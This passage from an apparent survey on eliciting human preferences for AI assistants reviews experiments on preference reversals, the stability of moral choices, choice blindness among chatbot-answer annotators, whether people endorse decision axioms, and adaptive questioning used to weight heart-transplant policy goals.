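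In their second experiment, the P bet offered an 80 percent chance of £12 and the $ bet a 25 percent chance of £50. Each of 184 participants chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose four times between each bet and each of eight guaranteed sums, from £4 to £11. The sum at which someone takes the bet about half the time estimates what the bet is worth to them. By this measure, only 13 people valued one bet more highly but usually chose the other.

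The same people also valued each bet four times by moving a slider, under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak payment scheme, which gave them a reason to answer accurately. Of these people, 117 usually chose the P bet but put a higher value on the $ bet, and only one did the opposite. Random errors would not be so one-sided. Eighty-five of the 117 chose the P bet all eight times but valued the $ bet at more than £12, the most the P bet could pay.

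Neither answer is absurd by itself. The $ bet pays £12.50 on average and the P bet £9.60, but a cautious person may still prefer the P bet because it is more likely to win. Loomes and Pogrebna take no position on which answers reveal the true preference.

People can also express different preferences when they choose between two options than when they match them by filling in a missing number to make the two equally good. In the beach-cleanup study from the first section, the complete cleanup was far more popular with people who chose than with a separate group who matched. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012) helped develop an explanation known as the prominence effect in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, first published in 1988. When people choose, they tend to take the option that is better on the attribute they consider most important, because that choice is easier to defend.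 Matching makes them work out how much of one attribute is worth a given amount of the other.

Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) tested this in two preregistered studies, reported in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*. In one scenario, a cancer treatment costs a million Swedish kronor per patient, and 1 percent of patients die from it. Participants stated the cost at which a second treatment, which kills nobody, would be equally good. Later they chose between the two, with the second treatment at the cost they had stated. Across this scenario and a similar one about paralysis, members of the Swedish public chose the safer treatment 92 percent of the time, and experts on health-care priorities 84 percent of the time.

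The effect clearly replicates, but these percentages do not show how large it is. Persson and colleagues excluded everyone who priced the safer treatment no higher than the riskier one, which left 660 of 1,217 members of the public in the cancer scenario. Those who remained were choosing between two treatments they had made equally good by their own stated values, so even a slight leaning toward safety would decide their choice. Someone who is indifferent can also choose the safer treatment every time without contradicting themselves. The beach study avoids this problem because the people who chose a program had not first made the two programs equally good.

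Other claims about context have weakened, including the claim that people judge an amount by its rank among other amounts they have seen. This is close to anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's judgments toward it. *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model* reports strong evidence that changing these ranks does not affect which gambles people choose or how strongly they prefer them. People did value the same gamble differently when its description brought a real-life setting to mind. The prices people give may be easier to shift than their choices, as the first section's evidence on randomly drawn prices suggests.

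### The same question on another day

A simpler test is to ask people the same question on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the questions were repeated in every session. The larger of the two studies had 52 participants. People gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time on the three repeated questions where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 percent of the time on the three that divided participants. Only five people never changed an answer to any of the six.

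People do not seem to have changed their answers out of haste. On the contested pairs, they took longer when they departed from their usual answer. On one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from it and 9.1 when they kept to it. A pop-up window let them change each choice before confirming it, and they did so less than 2 percent of the time. People were most likely to answer the same pair differently when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims.

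*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with many more people. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five planned sessions, which were about two days apart. Each patient in a pair had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the 60 pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers randomly reordered the patients and features each time so that participants would not remember the pairs.

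People changed their answers to these six pairs about 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. In the two easiest pairs, seven features favored one patient and one favored the other, while in the hardest, the features split four to four. In one hard pair, Patient A had waited nine years, could work ten more hours a week than Patient B and had no violent convictions. Patient B had waited seven years and had two violent convictions, but had four children to A's two and would gain 15 years of life instead of 10.

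These figures understate how often two answers disagree, because Keswani and colleagues count departures from the answer each person gave most often. Someone who departs from that answer 20 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, will give two different answers to the same question 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of the time. Pure guessing also produces a rate below 50 percent, because someone who tossed a coin for each of the six presentations in three sessions would usually favor one patient by luck and would depart from that majority only about 34 percent of the time. A rate of 20 percent is therefore more than half the rate expected from guessing.

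Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model of each person's decisions to each session. Models tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some disagreement is inevitable when each model is fitted to 60 answers. Boerstler and colleagues had measured how much by simulating people who apply one fixed rule without error. In their larger study, models fitted to different sessions of the simulated answers predicted the same choice for about 89 percent of all possible pairs. For real people, the figure was 80 percent for two sessions of the same person, only slightly higher than the 73 percent for two different people. More than half of the disagreement between models of the same person could therefore arise even if that person applied one rule consistently.

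The participants in both projects were lay people judging hypothetical cases. Doctors might answer more consistently, and people's answers might change more over months than they did over days.

### A change of mind or noise

Someone who favors Patient A on Monday and Patient B on Friday may have changed their moral view or may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow legitimate changes, such as those from reflection, and ignore the effects of fatigue, inattention and other arbitrary influences. To investigate the causes, they split participants at the median by how steady their answers to the repeated pairs were, and also by how steady their fitted models were from session to session.

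| Answers | Fitted model | People | What happened over the sessions | One explanation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more on their most important feature | They worked out what mattered to them | They grew tired of weighing the rest |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, from a more complex start | As above | As above |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept weighing many features | They deliberate over each case | Their views have not yet formed |
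| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They kept using many features but changed their importance | They treat each case separately | They answer partly at random |

The dividing lines are medians, so about half of the participants count as unstable on each measure, however steady people are in general. The table therefore shows different patterns of change, but not how common serious instability is.

In every row, the choices fit both explanations. The order of the answers helps a little, because someone who picks A four times and then B four times has probably changed in some lasting way, while someone who alternates irregularly probably has not. But a lasting change need not be legitimate. A participant who stops considering past crimes because they now think doing so is unfair gives the same answers as one who stops because they are tired of reading that line. Choices do not record these reasons,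 and deciding which reasons are legitimate also takes a value judgment, much like the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer must make.

If a change in someone's answers is legitimate, a system should give recent answers more weight, but if the change is noise, it should use all the answers and allow for errors. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate up to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the unstable group increased over time in three of four cases. Steady noise would have kept the error rate constant, so something about these people's decisions was changing over time.

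Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons along with their choices, but in their own data the two did not fully match. Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced their choices. These ratings matched the choices least well among people with stable answers, who relied on few features but reported using more.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

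*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a stronger reason to be wary of people's explanations. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers, as annotators do to produce training data for language models. After half of these choices, they had to explain their decision on a page that showed only the answer they had selected. In four trials per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Psychologists use such swaps to study choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice for the alternative.

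Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps. The other 91 percent went unnoticed or at least unmentioned. Some people defended the substitute in detail. One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's link with the morning star to the planet Venus, then, after the swap, praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet.

Wu concludes that the form of the task shapes the preferences annotators report. But people can fail to notice a swap and still have a preference. A diner may prefer one of two similar wines whenever they taste both, yet not notice if a waiter pours the other. Wu's participants saw a single unlabeled answer, so to notice the swap they had to remember the wording of a text they had just read for the first time. They also had little reason to suspect deception.

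Their explanations suggest that many people retained some trace of their original choice. In 69 of the 200 cases, the explanation described the answer the person had chosen. In 42 it described the substitute, and in 71 it was too vague to tell. Nine people who had not objected to any of their swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward. Wu did not ask anyone to choose from the same pair again, so the experiment does not show whether their choices were stable. Many pairs may also have been closely matched, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time.

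Wu cites older experiments that support the constructed-preference view more directly. When experimenters swapped people's choices between faces, people's later choices tended to follow the swapped ones. When experimenters secretly reversed people's answers about politics, it shifted how those people intended to vote. In these cases, people's belief that they had made a choice apparently helped to create the preference.

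Wu also studied how wrong labels affect a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons to score chatbot answers. Wu reversed a random share of the labels in a dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained two models on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Reversing about 16 percent of the labels halved the smaller model's average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers, while the larger model's halved at about 33 percent. But the smaller model's accuracy at identifying the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30 percent.

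The Bradley–Terry formula explains why accuracy holds up so well. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, which implies a difference in utility of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Reversing 22 percent of the labels at random lowers A's share to 67 percent and roughly halves the difference, to 0.70, but A still ranks first. Random reversals make a model less confident without changing the ranking it should learn, until half the labels are wrong and they contain no information. At that point, using the model to pick the best of 64 chatbot answers was no better than picking at random.

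Label errors do more damage when they fall on particular pairs than when they are random. When Wu reversed a random 30 percent of labels, the smaller model changed its verdict on about 20 percent of test pairs. That rose to 40 percent when Wu instead reversed the 30 percent of labels where the two answers had the closest scores. Constructed preferences could cause errors of this kind if the form of the question pushes many people the same way on close pairs. But Wu chose these error rates rather than measuring them in annotators. The 91 percent figure doesn't measure the share of real labels that are wrong either, because the secret swaps came after participants had made their choices.

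### When neither option is better

A person who changes their answer may have no preference between the two options. They may be indifferent, meaning the options are equally good for them, or unable to compare the options. A utility function can represent indifference but not an inability to compare, because any two numbers are either equal or ordered.

The usual way to distinguish indifference from incomparability is to improve one option slightly. Suppose a traveler cannot choose between a week in Rome and a week of hiking in Norway. If they are indifferent, taking $20 off the price of the Rome trip should make them prefer Rome. If they still have no preference, they were not indifferent, and the two trips are incomparable for them.

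This test is hard to apply to noisy choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, improving one of two equally good options by 0.1 raises its share of choices from 50 to 52.5 percent. Detecting the difference with reasonable confidence would take about 1,600 answers. Even if the share did not change, the traveler might have overlooked the discount.

Experimenters can instead vary one side of the choice over a wide range and see how sharply people switch. Loomes and Pogrebna illustrate this with a hypothetical person who always takes the P bet over £7 and never over £8, so their valuation is precise to within a pound. The same person always prefers the $ bet to £5 and never to £11, but answers inconsistently from £6 to £10. The experiment's real participants also valued the $ bet less precisely. The typical standard deviation of a person's four slider valuations was £2.89 for the $ bet and £0.58 for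 the P bet. Incomparability would produce a wide range like this, but so could noisy answers about a precise value. Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer to respond to contested pairs, which makes carelessness less likely, but people may hesitate either because the options are incomparable or because their judgments of a precise value are noisy.

Letting people answer "equally good" or "I can't compare them" is more direct, but it relies on them knowing which is true. A forced choice hides whether they are indifferent or unable to compare the options. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone with a perfectly stable rule may still pick different patients on different days if the rule ranks those patients equally. They recommend modeling indifference explicitly, and add that indifference doesn't make the decision unimportant, since the patients are not indifferent to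 the outcome.

### What stable answers can show

The best reply to the constructed-preference view is that people rarely change their answers on easy pairs. They change them mainly when two options are about equally good to them, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and in an ordinary purchase, choosing the worse of two such options does little harm. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that asking once may be enough when people have clear preferences, or when 80 to 90 percent stability is acceptable.

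But a constructed preference can also be stable, if the person constructs it the same way each time. The 85 people who chose the P bet all eight times would seem to have a settled preference if asked only for choices, yet their valuations implied that they preferred the $ bet. Repeating either question would have made a researcher more confident in the answer without revealing the conflict.

Easy pairs also reveal little about how people make trade-offs. Nearly everyone may agree to help a patient who has the stronger claim on almost every feature, but this does not show how many years of waiting should outweigh having another child to support. To learn that, a questioner needs pairs near the point where the person would switch, and answers are least stable there. Adaptive methods have the same problem because they home in on this point.

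The two views are compatible if people have firm preferences between very different options but only a rough idea of how much of one thing they would trade for another. More answers would then narrow an assistant's estimate at first, but within the range where people are unsure, the result would depend on the type of question as well as on the person. The assistant could show people their conflicting answers and let them decide which to revise.

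## Which rules people want their decisions to follow

Some people have a rule for settling conflicts between their own answers. Suppose a traveler picks the direct flight over the one-stop flight, the one-stop flight over the overnight flight, and the overnight flight over the direct one. If the traveler thinks one of these choices must be wrong, they want their choices to be transitive, which is a procedural preference. Another traveler might see nothing to correct in the same three choices.

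The methods in the earlier sections apply such rules on the person's behalf. An assistant that ranks ten flights with at most 25 comparisons infers at least 20 of the 45 pairs from transitivity instead of asking about them. If the traveler wants their choices to be transitive, the assistant is following their wishes, even on pairs where they would have answered differently, but otherwise it is overruling them.

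### Letting a rule decide

Economists call such rules axioms. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether 110 people, mostly undergraduates, wanted their choices to follow six axioms. Participants saw each rule as a diagram in which colored circles stood for unspecified lotteries with prizes of up to $30.

| Axiom | What it requires | Wanted it | Wanted its opposite |
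|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | If A gives a better chance than B of winning more than any given amount, you pick A over B | 90% | 9% |
| Consistency | If you pick A over B once, you always do | 85% | 5% |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, you pick A over C | 83% | 11% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, you also pick A from A and B | 83% | 12% |
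| Independence | If you pick A over B, you pick a gamble between A and C over the same gamble between B and C | 83% | 14% |
| Branch independence | If you pick a gamble between A and C over the same gamble between B and C, you do the same when D replaces C in both | 82% | 15% |

Participants had a financial reason to answer truthfully. For each rule, they said whether they wanted it to determine their choice or would rather choose themselves, and the computer could select that decision for payment. If it selected the rule on irrelevant alternatives, for example, the participant first picked one of three lotteries, say A. Participants who had said they wanted the rule then automatically received A instead of B, while the others chose between A and B. Anyone who expected a rule to give them the option they liked less therefore had a reason to turn it down.

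The incentive is imperfect because people who find choosing tiresome may accept a rule that is only mostly right. Rejecting a rule also does not show disagreement with it, since someone who agrees with the rule and expects to follow it anyway has no reason to hand over the choice. When Nielsen and Rehbeck charged another group $1 to make their own choices, that group wanted the rules slightly more often.

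The last column of the table shows how many people wanted to follow the control axioms, which reverse each rule's conclusion. The control for transitivity, for instance, requires someone who picks A over B and B over C to pick C over A. People who wanted to please the experimenter, save effort or avoid responsibility would have had the same reasons to accept the controls, but on average only 11 percent of all participants accepted them. Six filler rules about unrelated lotteries made it harder to notice that each rule was paired with its opposite.

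In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between lotteries that earlier studies had used to produce violations. In one example, a participant picks a 20 percent chance of $10 over both a 40 percent chance of $6 and a 20 percent chance of $7. When the $7 lottery is removed, they switch to the 40 percent chance of $6. The $7 lottery is plainly worse than the $10 lottery, but it makes the $10 lottery look good by comparison.

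Wanting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. Participants broke rules they had wanted on 30 percent of the relevant questions and rules they had not wanted on 24 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the third stage, each participant saw every conflict between a rule they had wanted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. In 47 percent of the 468 conflicts with the real axioms, they changed their choices to fit the rule. They dropped the rule in 13 percent and left the conflict unresolved in 37 percent.

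| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed the choice to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six controls | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

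The 47 percent figure depends heavily on stochastic dominance, which produced two fifths of the conflicts. If each axiom counted equally, the figure would be 57 percent.

Some people may have left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. Participants did nothing about 31 percent of the first conflicts they saw for an axiom and 40 percent of the last. In the group that paid $1 to choose for themselves, which had more conflicts to work through, the figures were 33 and 65 percent.

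### Which rules survive a conflict

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the data one axiom at a time. They obtained the same totals, and for every axiom far more people wanted the rule than its opposite. They then compared how often people changed their choices to fit an axiom with how often they did so to fit its control. The axiom had a clear advantage only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

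This result is weak evidence about two of the other axioms, consistency and branch independence. There were only seven conflicts with the control for consistency, because few people wanted to follow that control, and only eight with the control for branch independence, which only one question tested. People resolved 79 percent of their conflicts with consistency in its favor, which gives little reason to think they reject it.

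The evidence against independence is much stronger. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it separately on 500 people online, and 75 percent wanted to follow the rule while 25 percent wanted to follow its opposite. But when people's choices conflicted with a rule they wanted to follow, they changed their choices to fit it 31 percent of the time, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. They also dropped the two rules about equally often.

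Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. On average, participants who wanted to follow the rule but had broken it fixed 21 percent of their violations, compared with 7 percent for the control. The advantage is real but much smaller than in the laboratory, where the figures were about 71 and 17 percent. Of the online participants, 51 percent also wanted to follow the deliberately bad rule, so many had probably misread it or were accepting whatever they saw.

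People may have good reasons to break independence. Suppose someone picks $20 for certain over an 80 percent chance of $30, but picks a 20 percent chance of $30 over a 25 percent chance of $20. The second pair is the same as the first, except that the person has only a one-in-four chance of getting to play, so independence requires the same choice in both. But only the first pair includes a sure thing, and someone who gives it up and wins nothing may blame themselves.

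In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed people written arguments for and against independence, and many continued to violate it. The study had only 29 participants and used hypothetical choices, but Bayle and colleagues report that two recent, much larger studies had the same result. They take this as a sign that people who violate independence are rejecting the rule rather than making a mistake.

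Bayle and colleagues also suggest that people may not recognize when they violate the more complicated axioms. The three rules with the most unresolved conflicts all involve mixing lotteries. The results for stochastic dominance support this explanation. Ninety percent of people wanted to follow this rule, and it is hard to see why anyone would want a lower chance of winning more money, yet they left about half of their conflicts with it unresolved.

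Whether people obey stochastic dominance also depends on how they see the lotteries. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, offered this choice in a laboratory in Bonn:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Lotteries A and B both pay €30 with a 20 percent chance. A pays €9 with a 42 percent chance and B with a 38 percent chance, so A dominates B. But someone who picks A could get nothing and see that B would have paid €30. To avoid that regret, a person might pick B even knowing that A dominates it.

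Across two formats that showed what each lottery would pay in the same event, 52 percent of 237 people violated stochastic dominance at least once. None of the 112 people who saw a third format did, which listed each lottery's prizes in increasing order with their chances. The list made it easier to see which lottery was better, but it also hid the reason for regret, so either confusion or regret could explain the violations in the first two formats.

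If people reject independence only because it is hard to grasp, they should accept it when it is split into simpler rules. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tested this with hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They split independence into six rules, each requiring people to make the same choice when they see the same options presented in two ways. For example, one diagram showed a 50 percent chance followed by another 50 percent chance, while a second showed the combined 25 percent chance.

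The experiment had 596 student participants, and 237 of them returned for a second session two to four weeks later. When someone's answers differed, the program showed both and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Among the students who returned, 22.4 percent of possible inconsistencies occurred at the start and 8.4 percent at the end of the second session. For intransitive choices, the share fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent.

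People broke one of the six rules about as often at the end (14.2 percent of possible cases) as at the start (13.9 percent). In the hypothetical plan, people choose at age 35 between a safe investment and a risky one, and those who take the risk may choose again at 50. The rule requires the choice at 50 to be the same whether or not the person turned down the safe investment earlier. For some people who broke the rule, the investment they gave up may be a legitimate consideration. But Benjamin and colleagues found that about as many people became more cautious as became bolder, which does not fit the simple theory they tested.

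People therefore support transitivity in both the laboratory and the retirement study. Independence gets little support as a single rule but much more when it is split into parts. An assistant that uses transitivity to fill in a ranking relies on a better-supported rule than one that works out utilities from choices between gambles, which depends on independence.

### Who counts as rejecting a rule

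Herweg and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about the axioms, including transitivity. They left out the control axioms because they suspected that these absurd rules had made the real ones look better. They called the rules "choice assistants" instead of decision rules, and let people revise all their choices related to an axiom at once, including those that did not conflict with it. Their version of consistency required people to treat two lotteries alike if both offered the same prizes with the same chances.

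In this experiment, 83 percent of people wanted to follow stochastic dominance and 68 percent transitivity, but only 54 percent wanted to follow consistency and 40 percent branch independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck had found 82 percent support for branch independence. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell what caused the gap, but procedural preferences, like substantive ones, evidently depend on how people are asked. As in the other experiments, wanting to follow an axiom made no difference to behavior, since people who wanted to follow it broke it in 41 percent of cases and people who didn't broke it in 39 percent.

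Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ends up wanting the axiom and making choices that fit it, and intentional if the person ends up not wanting the axiom and still breaking it. About 70 percent of the violations in these two categories were intentional. This seems to contradict Nielsen and Rehbeck, who showed conflicts only to people who had initially wanted the axiom. Their results therefore excluded people who never wanted an axiom, broke it and saw no reason to change. When Herweg and colleagues also excluded these people, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom.

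| Axiom | Intentional, all participants | Intentional, only those who wanted the axiom at first |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Both approaches are biased. Leaving out people who never wanted a rule removes the clearest cases of rejection. Including them counts everyone who wanted to make their own choices, broke the rule without caring and then clicked through the revision screens as rejecting it. In only 29 percent of the intentional violations, the person had wanted the rule at first and then dropped it. In the rest, the person had never asked for the rule, which, as the payment scheme shows, does not mean that they disagreed with it. The 70 percent figure therefore probably overestimates deliberate rejection.

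Of the 237 participants, about 26 never broke an axiom, 26 broke axioms only by mistake, and 55 did so only intentionally. More than half showed a mixture or a pattern with no clear meaning.

### From "revised" to "mistaken"

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat a choice as a mistake if the person changes it to fit a rule they still want. They argue that people know more at the revision stage, where they can see the rule and their choices side by side. But people might also revise a choice to please the experimenter, or because they dislike seeing a conflict on the screen.

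The control axioms test both possibilities, because the revision screens used the same wording for good and bad rules. When people resolved a conflict by changing only the choice or only the rule, they changed the choice 79 percent of the time if the rule was a real axiom and 36 percent of the time if it was a control. Pressure to agree therefore cannot explain the whole effect. The 36 percent is still a reason for caution, because in those cases people gave up reasonable choices to satisfy a rule designed to be unreasonable.

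People who accept the opposite of an axiom may be unusual, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also separately analyzed those who had wanted to follow both the axiom and its opposite. These people changed their choices in 40 percent of conflicts with the axiom and 19 percent of conflicts with its opposite.

Benjamin and colleagues object that people may find an abstract rule attractive because it is simple and nothing in its diagram reminds them why they might want to break it. The controls cannot answer this objection, because a rule's absurd opposite does not supply that reason either. The controls can detect people who agree with everything, but not people who are drawn to a sensible-looking rule because they haven't seen the reasons against it.

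As a safeguard, Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider choices that already agreed. Students who came to both sessions changed these only 1.9 percent of the time, compared with 46.0 percent when the choices conflicted. This shows that an invitation to revise does not by itself make people revise. But it cannot rule out that students revised conflicting choices merely because they like to be consistent, since choices that already agree contain no inconsistency to fix. The researchers also regret telling students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another in the next, because the word suggests an error.

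The second session is a better test, because students who only wanted to remove conflicts could have settled on different choices in each session. The students' final choices in the two sessions agreed 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 68.1 percent for their initial choices. The increase is too large to be chance and suggests that reconsidering brought people closer to a lasting preference. But it is only four percentage points, and more than a quarter of the final choices still differed.

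Wanting to be consistent may also be a preference worth respecting. A traveler who values consistency for its own sake is better off by their own standards after revising. But the revision shows that they had failed to follow their own rule, not that they had misjudged how much they liked either flight.

Many revisions may also have mattered little to the people who made them. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants wrote that the inconsistent choices were "the ones that troubled me most to choose". If two options are almost equally good, a person loses almost nothing by following a rule, and the revision is weak evidence of which option they prefer.

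Revising also doesn't always reflect deeper thought. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave their online participants a test of the tendency to check an intuitive but wrong answer. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence in 36 percent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17 percent. Those who scored above average did each about equally often. People who changed their choices to fit the rule made their first click after 28 seconds on average, and those who dropped it after 41 seconds. Quick answers can be a sign of a strong preference, but one would also expect them from people who defer to a rule without examining it.

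When students revised an inconsistent choice, 46 percent said that they had made a mistake at first, and 38 percent said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the rule, but the constructed-preference view also predicts the second. The questions may have created these students' preferences instead of revealing them.

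Benjamin and colleagues looked for a way to present the choices so that people's first answers would match their reconsidered ones, which would have made reconsideration unnecessary. They found none, and people did not tend to revise toward the answers they had given in the simpler formats.

### Rules for choosing between rules

Each of these experiments relies on the rule that later and better-informed answers count for more, which its participants did not choose. A researcher could ask people whether they accept this rule, but they would answer at a particular moment and in response to a particular wording, so the researcher would need another rule to decide how much that answer counts. This starts a regress, because every question about procedure is answered through some procedure.

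Suppose a traveler tells an assistant in January, "When my answers conflict, follow what I planned in advance." In April, tired and standing in an airport, they say, "Follow whatever I told you last." Each rule supports itself, because the January statement was made in advance and the April statement is the most recent. If the assistant asks in June which rule to use, the new answer is decisive under the April rule, but the assistant can ignore it under the January rule.

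The regress is often harmless. If both rules lead to the same booking, the assistant has no reason to ask which is correct, just as it has no reason to ask about a checked bag that every fare includes. The problem remains when the rules lead to different bookings and the difference matters to the traveler.

Armstrong has proposed settling such conflicts using the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. If a traveler sometimes wants the cheapest flight and sometimes the most comfortable one, but also wishes they worried less about money, that wish gives comfort more weight. This leaves the decision to the person as far as possible. His theorem with Mindermann still applies, because statements about meta-preferences are also behavior.

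People have never considered most of the conflicts they might face, so Armstrong also relies on how a person would judge a situation if someone briefly described it to them for the first time. He calls these cases one-step hypotheticals. The description has to be short because a long series of questions can change the person's views, and a skillful questioner could lead them to almost any conclusion.

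Keeping the questions short limits this influence but doesn't remove it. An assistant could ask "Should your choices follow this rule?" or "Here is a case where you broke the rule. What would you like to change?" In the laboratory, 83 percent of people said yes to the first question about independence, but those who then broke the rule changed their choices to fit it in only 34 percent of conflicts. An assistant that asked both questions would still have to decide which answer matters more.

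Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, objects that many people's meta-preferences are poor. Someone might sincerely want to believe whatever their political party believes, or never to reconsider anything they decided at twenty. A system that let such wishes override the person's other preferences could make small errors much worse. The experiments give this worry some support, since half the online participants in Bayle and colleagues' replication asked for a rule that nobody should want.

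One reply is that meta-preferences need not override ordinary preferences. If a system weighed the two against each other, as Franklin and colleagues suggest, a bad rule that someone accepted after thirty seconds would count for little against the choices they make every day. This weighing does not help when someone holds a bad rule strongly.

Another reply is that people can correct a poor rule once they see what it does. When Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had wanted to follow both an axiom and its opposite, the program showed them the two rules together. Of those who then dropped just one, 89 percent dropped the opposite and kept the axiom. But the comparison worked because the experimenters had paired a bad rule with a better one, and for most real conflicts there is no agreement on which rule is better.

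The designer could also exclude the worst meta-preferences or supply defaults where a person has none. This ends the regress, but it relies on the designer's own view of how people should make decisions. A user who disagrees can object only if the system shows them which rule it is using.

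## Adaptive comparison questions tested on people

Most evidence that well-chosen questions save time comes from simulations, in which the researcher knows the true utility function and can check the estimate against it. With real people, researchers have to judge a method indirectly, by checking whether it predicts a person's later choices, whether the person likes what it recommends, or whether its estimates match how the person behaves outside the study.

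### Weighing the goals of a transplant system

Zilberstein and colleagues used the first of these checks in their study of heart transplants. Each question compared two possible results of a national policy for allocating donor hearts. The table shows one question and the average weight that participants' answers gave to each measure.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
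| Years of life gained per donor heart | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0.37 |
| Patients without a transplant who survive a year on the waiting list | 53.5% | 67.4% | 0.28 |
| Patients who receive a heart within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 62.6% | 57.2% | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% | 0.10 |
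| Average distance a heart travels | 854 miles | 805 miles | 0.04 |

Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call". To combine the measures, the researchers converted each from a fixed range, such as 5 to 22 years of life, to a scale from 0 to 1. For someone with the average weights, B scores about 0.08 higher than A, almost entirely because more patients survive the wait.

The researchers' hybrid method first asked up to 30 cutting-plane questions. If these had not narrowed the weights enough, it used sieving to search millions of hypothetical outcomes for the participant's favorite. Finding the favorite gives the weights because the squares of each outcome's six scores add up to 1. Doing better on one measure therefore means doing worse on another, and a person's favorite outcome has scores in the same proportions as their weights. With only two measures and weights in the ratio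 3 to 4, for example, the favorite is (0.6, 0.8).

Twenty-six people finished, after answering between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. The researchers excluded another 22 people who gave up after an average of 8.3 questions. The results therefore describe people willing to answer dozens of questions about six statistics at once, who may have had clearer views than those who left.

Each participant then compared ten random pairs, and their estimated weights correctly predicted 75.8 percent of the answers. Twelve answers were "too close to call", which the model could predict only if it gave both options exactly the same utility. Excluding these answers, its accuracy was 80.0 percent.

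Accuracy on all the answers rises to 91.2 percent if a wrong prediction counts as correct whenever the model rated the two options within 0.1 of each other. This allowance is generous. For someone with the average weights, either answer to the question in the table would count as correct, even though Policy B would prevent about 690 deaths a year on the waiting list. By a rough calculation, about six in ten random pairs would fall within the allowance for such a person, so random answers would count as matching the model about 80 percent of the time.

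When the "too close to call" answers are excluded, the tolerance reduces the error rate from 20.0 to 6.4 percent, so about two thirds of the errors were on pairs that were close according to the model. Some of these errors may have come from participants answering inconsistently, as in the kidney studies. The heart study did not report repeating any pairs, so its results cannot distinguish inconsistent answers from wrong weights.

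Thirteen participants had also explained some of their choices in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues gave these explanations and the participants' earlier answers to three language models. In principle, the models could detect preferences that fixed weights miss, such as a minimum acceptable survival rate.

| Method | Accuracy on these 13 people's answers |
|---|---|
| Linear utility | 82.3% |
| Language model with answers and explanations | 64.6–73.1% |
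| Language model that also sees the linear prediction | 72.3–79.2% |
| Linear utility for clear differences, language model for close ones | 74.6–77.7% |

The best language-model result is only about four answers out of 130 behind the linear model, and at least two of the three language models were small, so a stronger model might do better. But the explanations did not help these models improve on a prediction they had already been given.

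### What the weights changed

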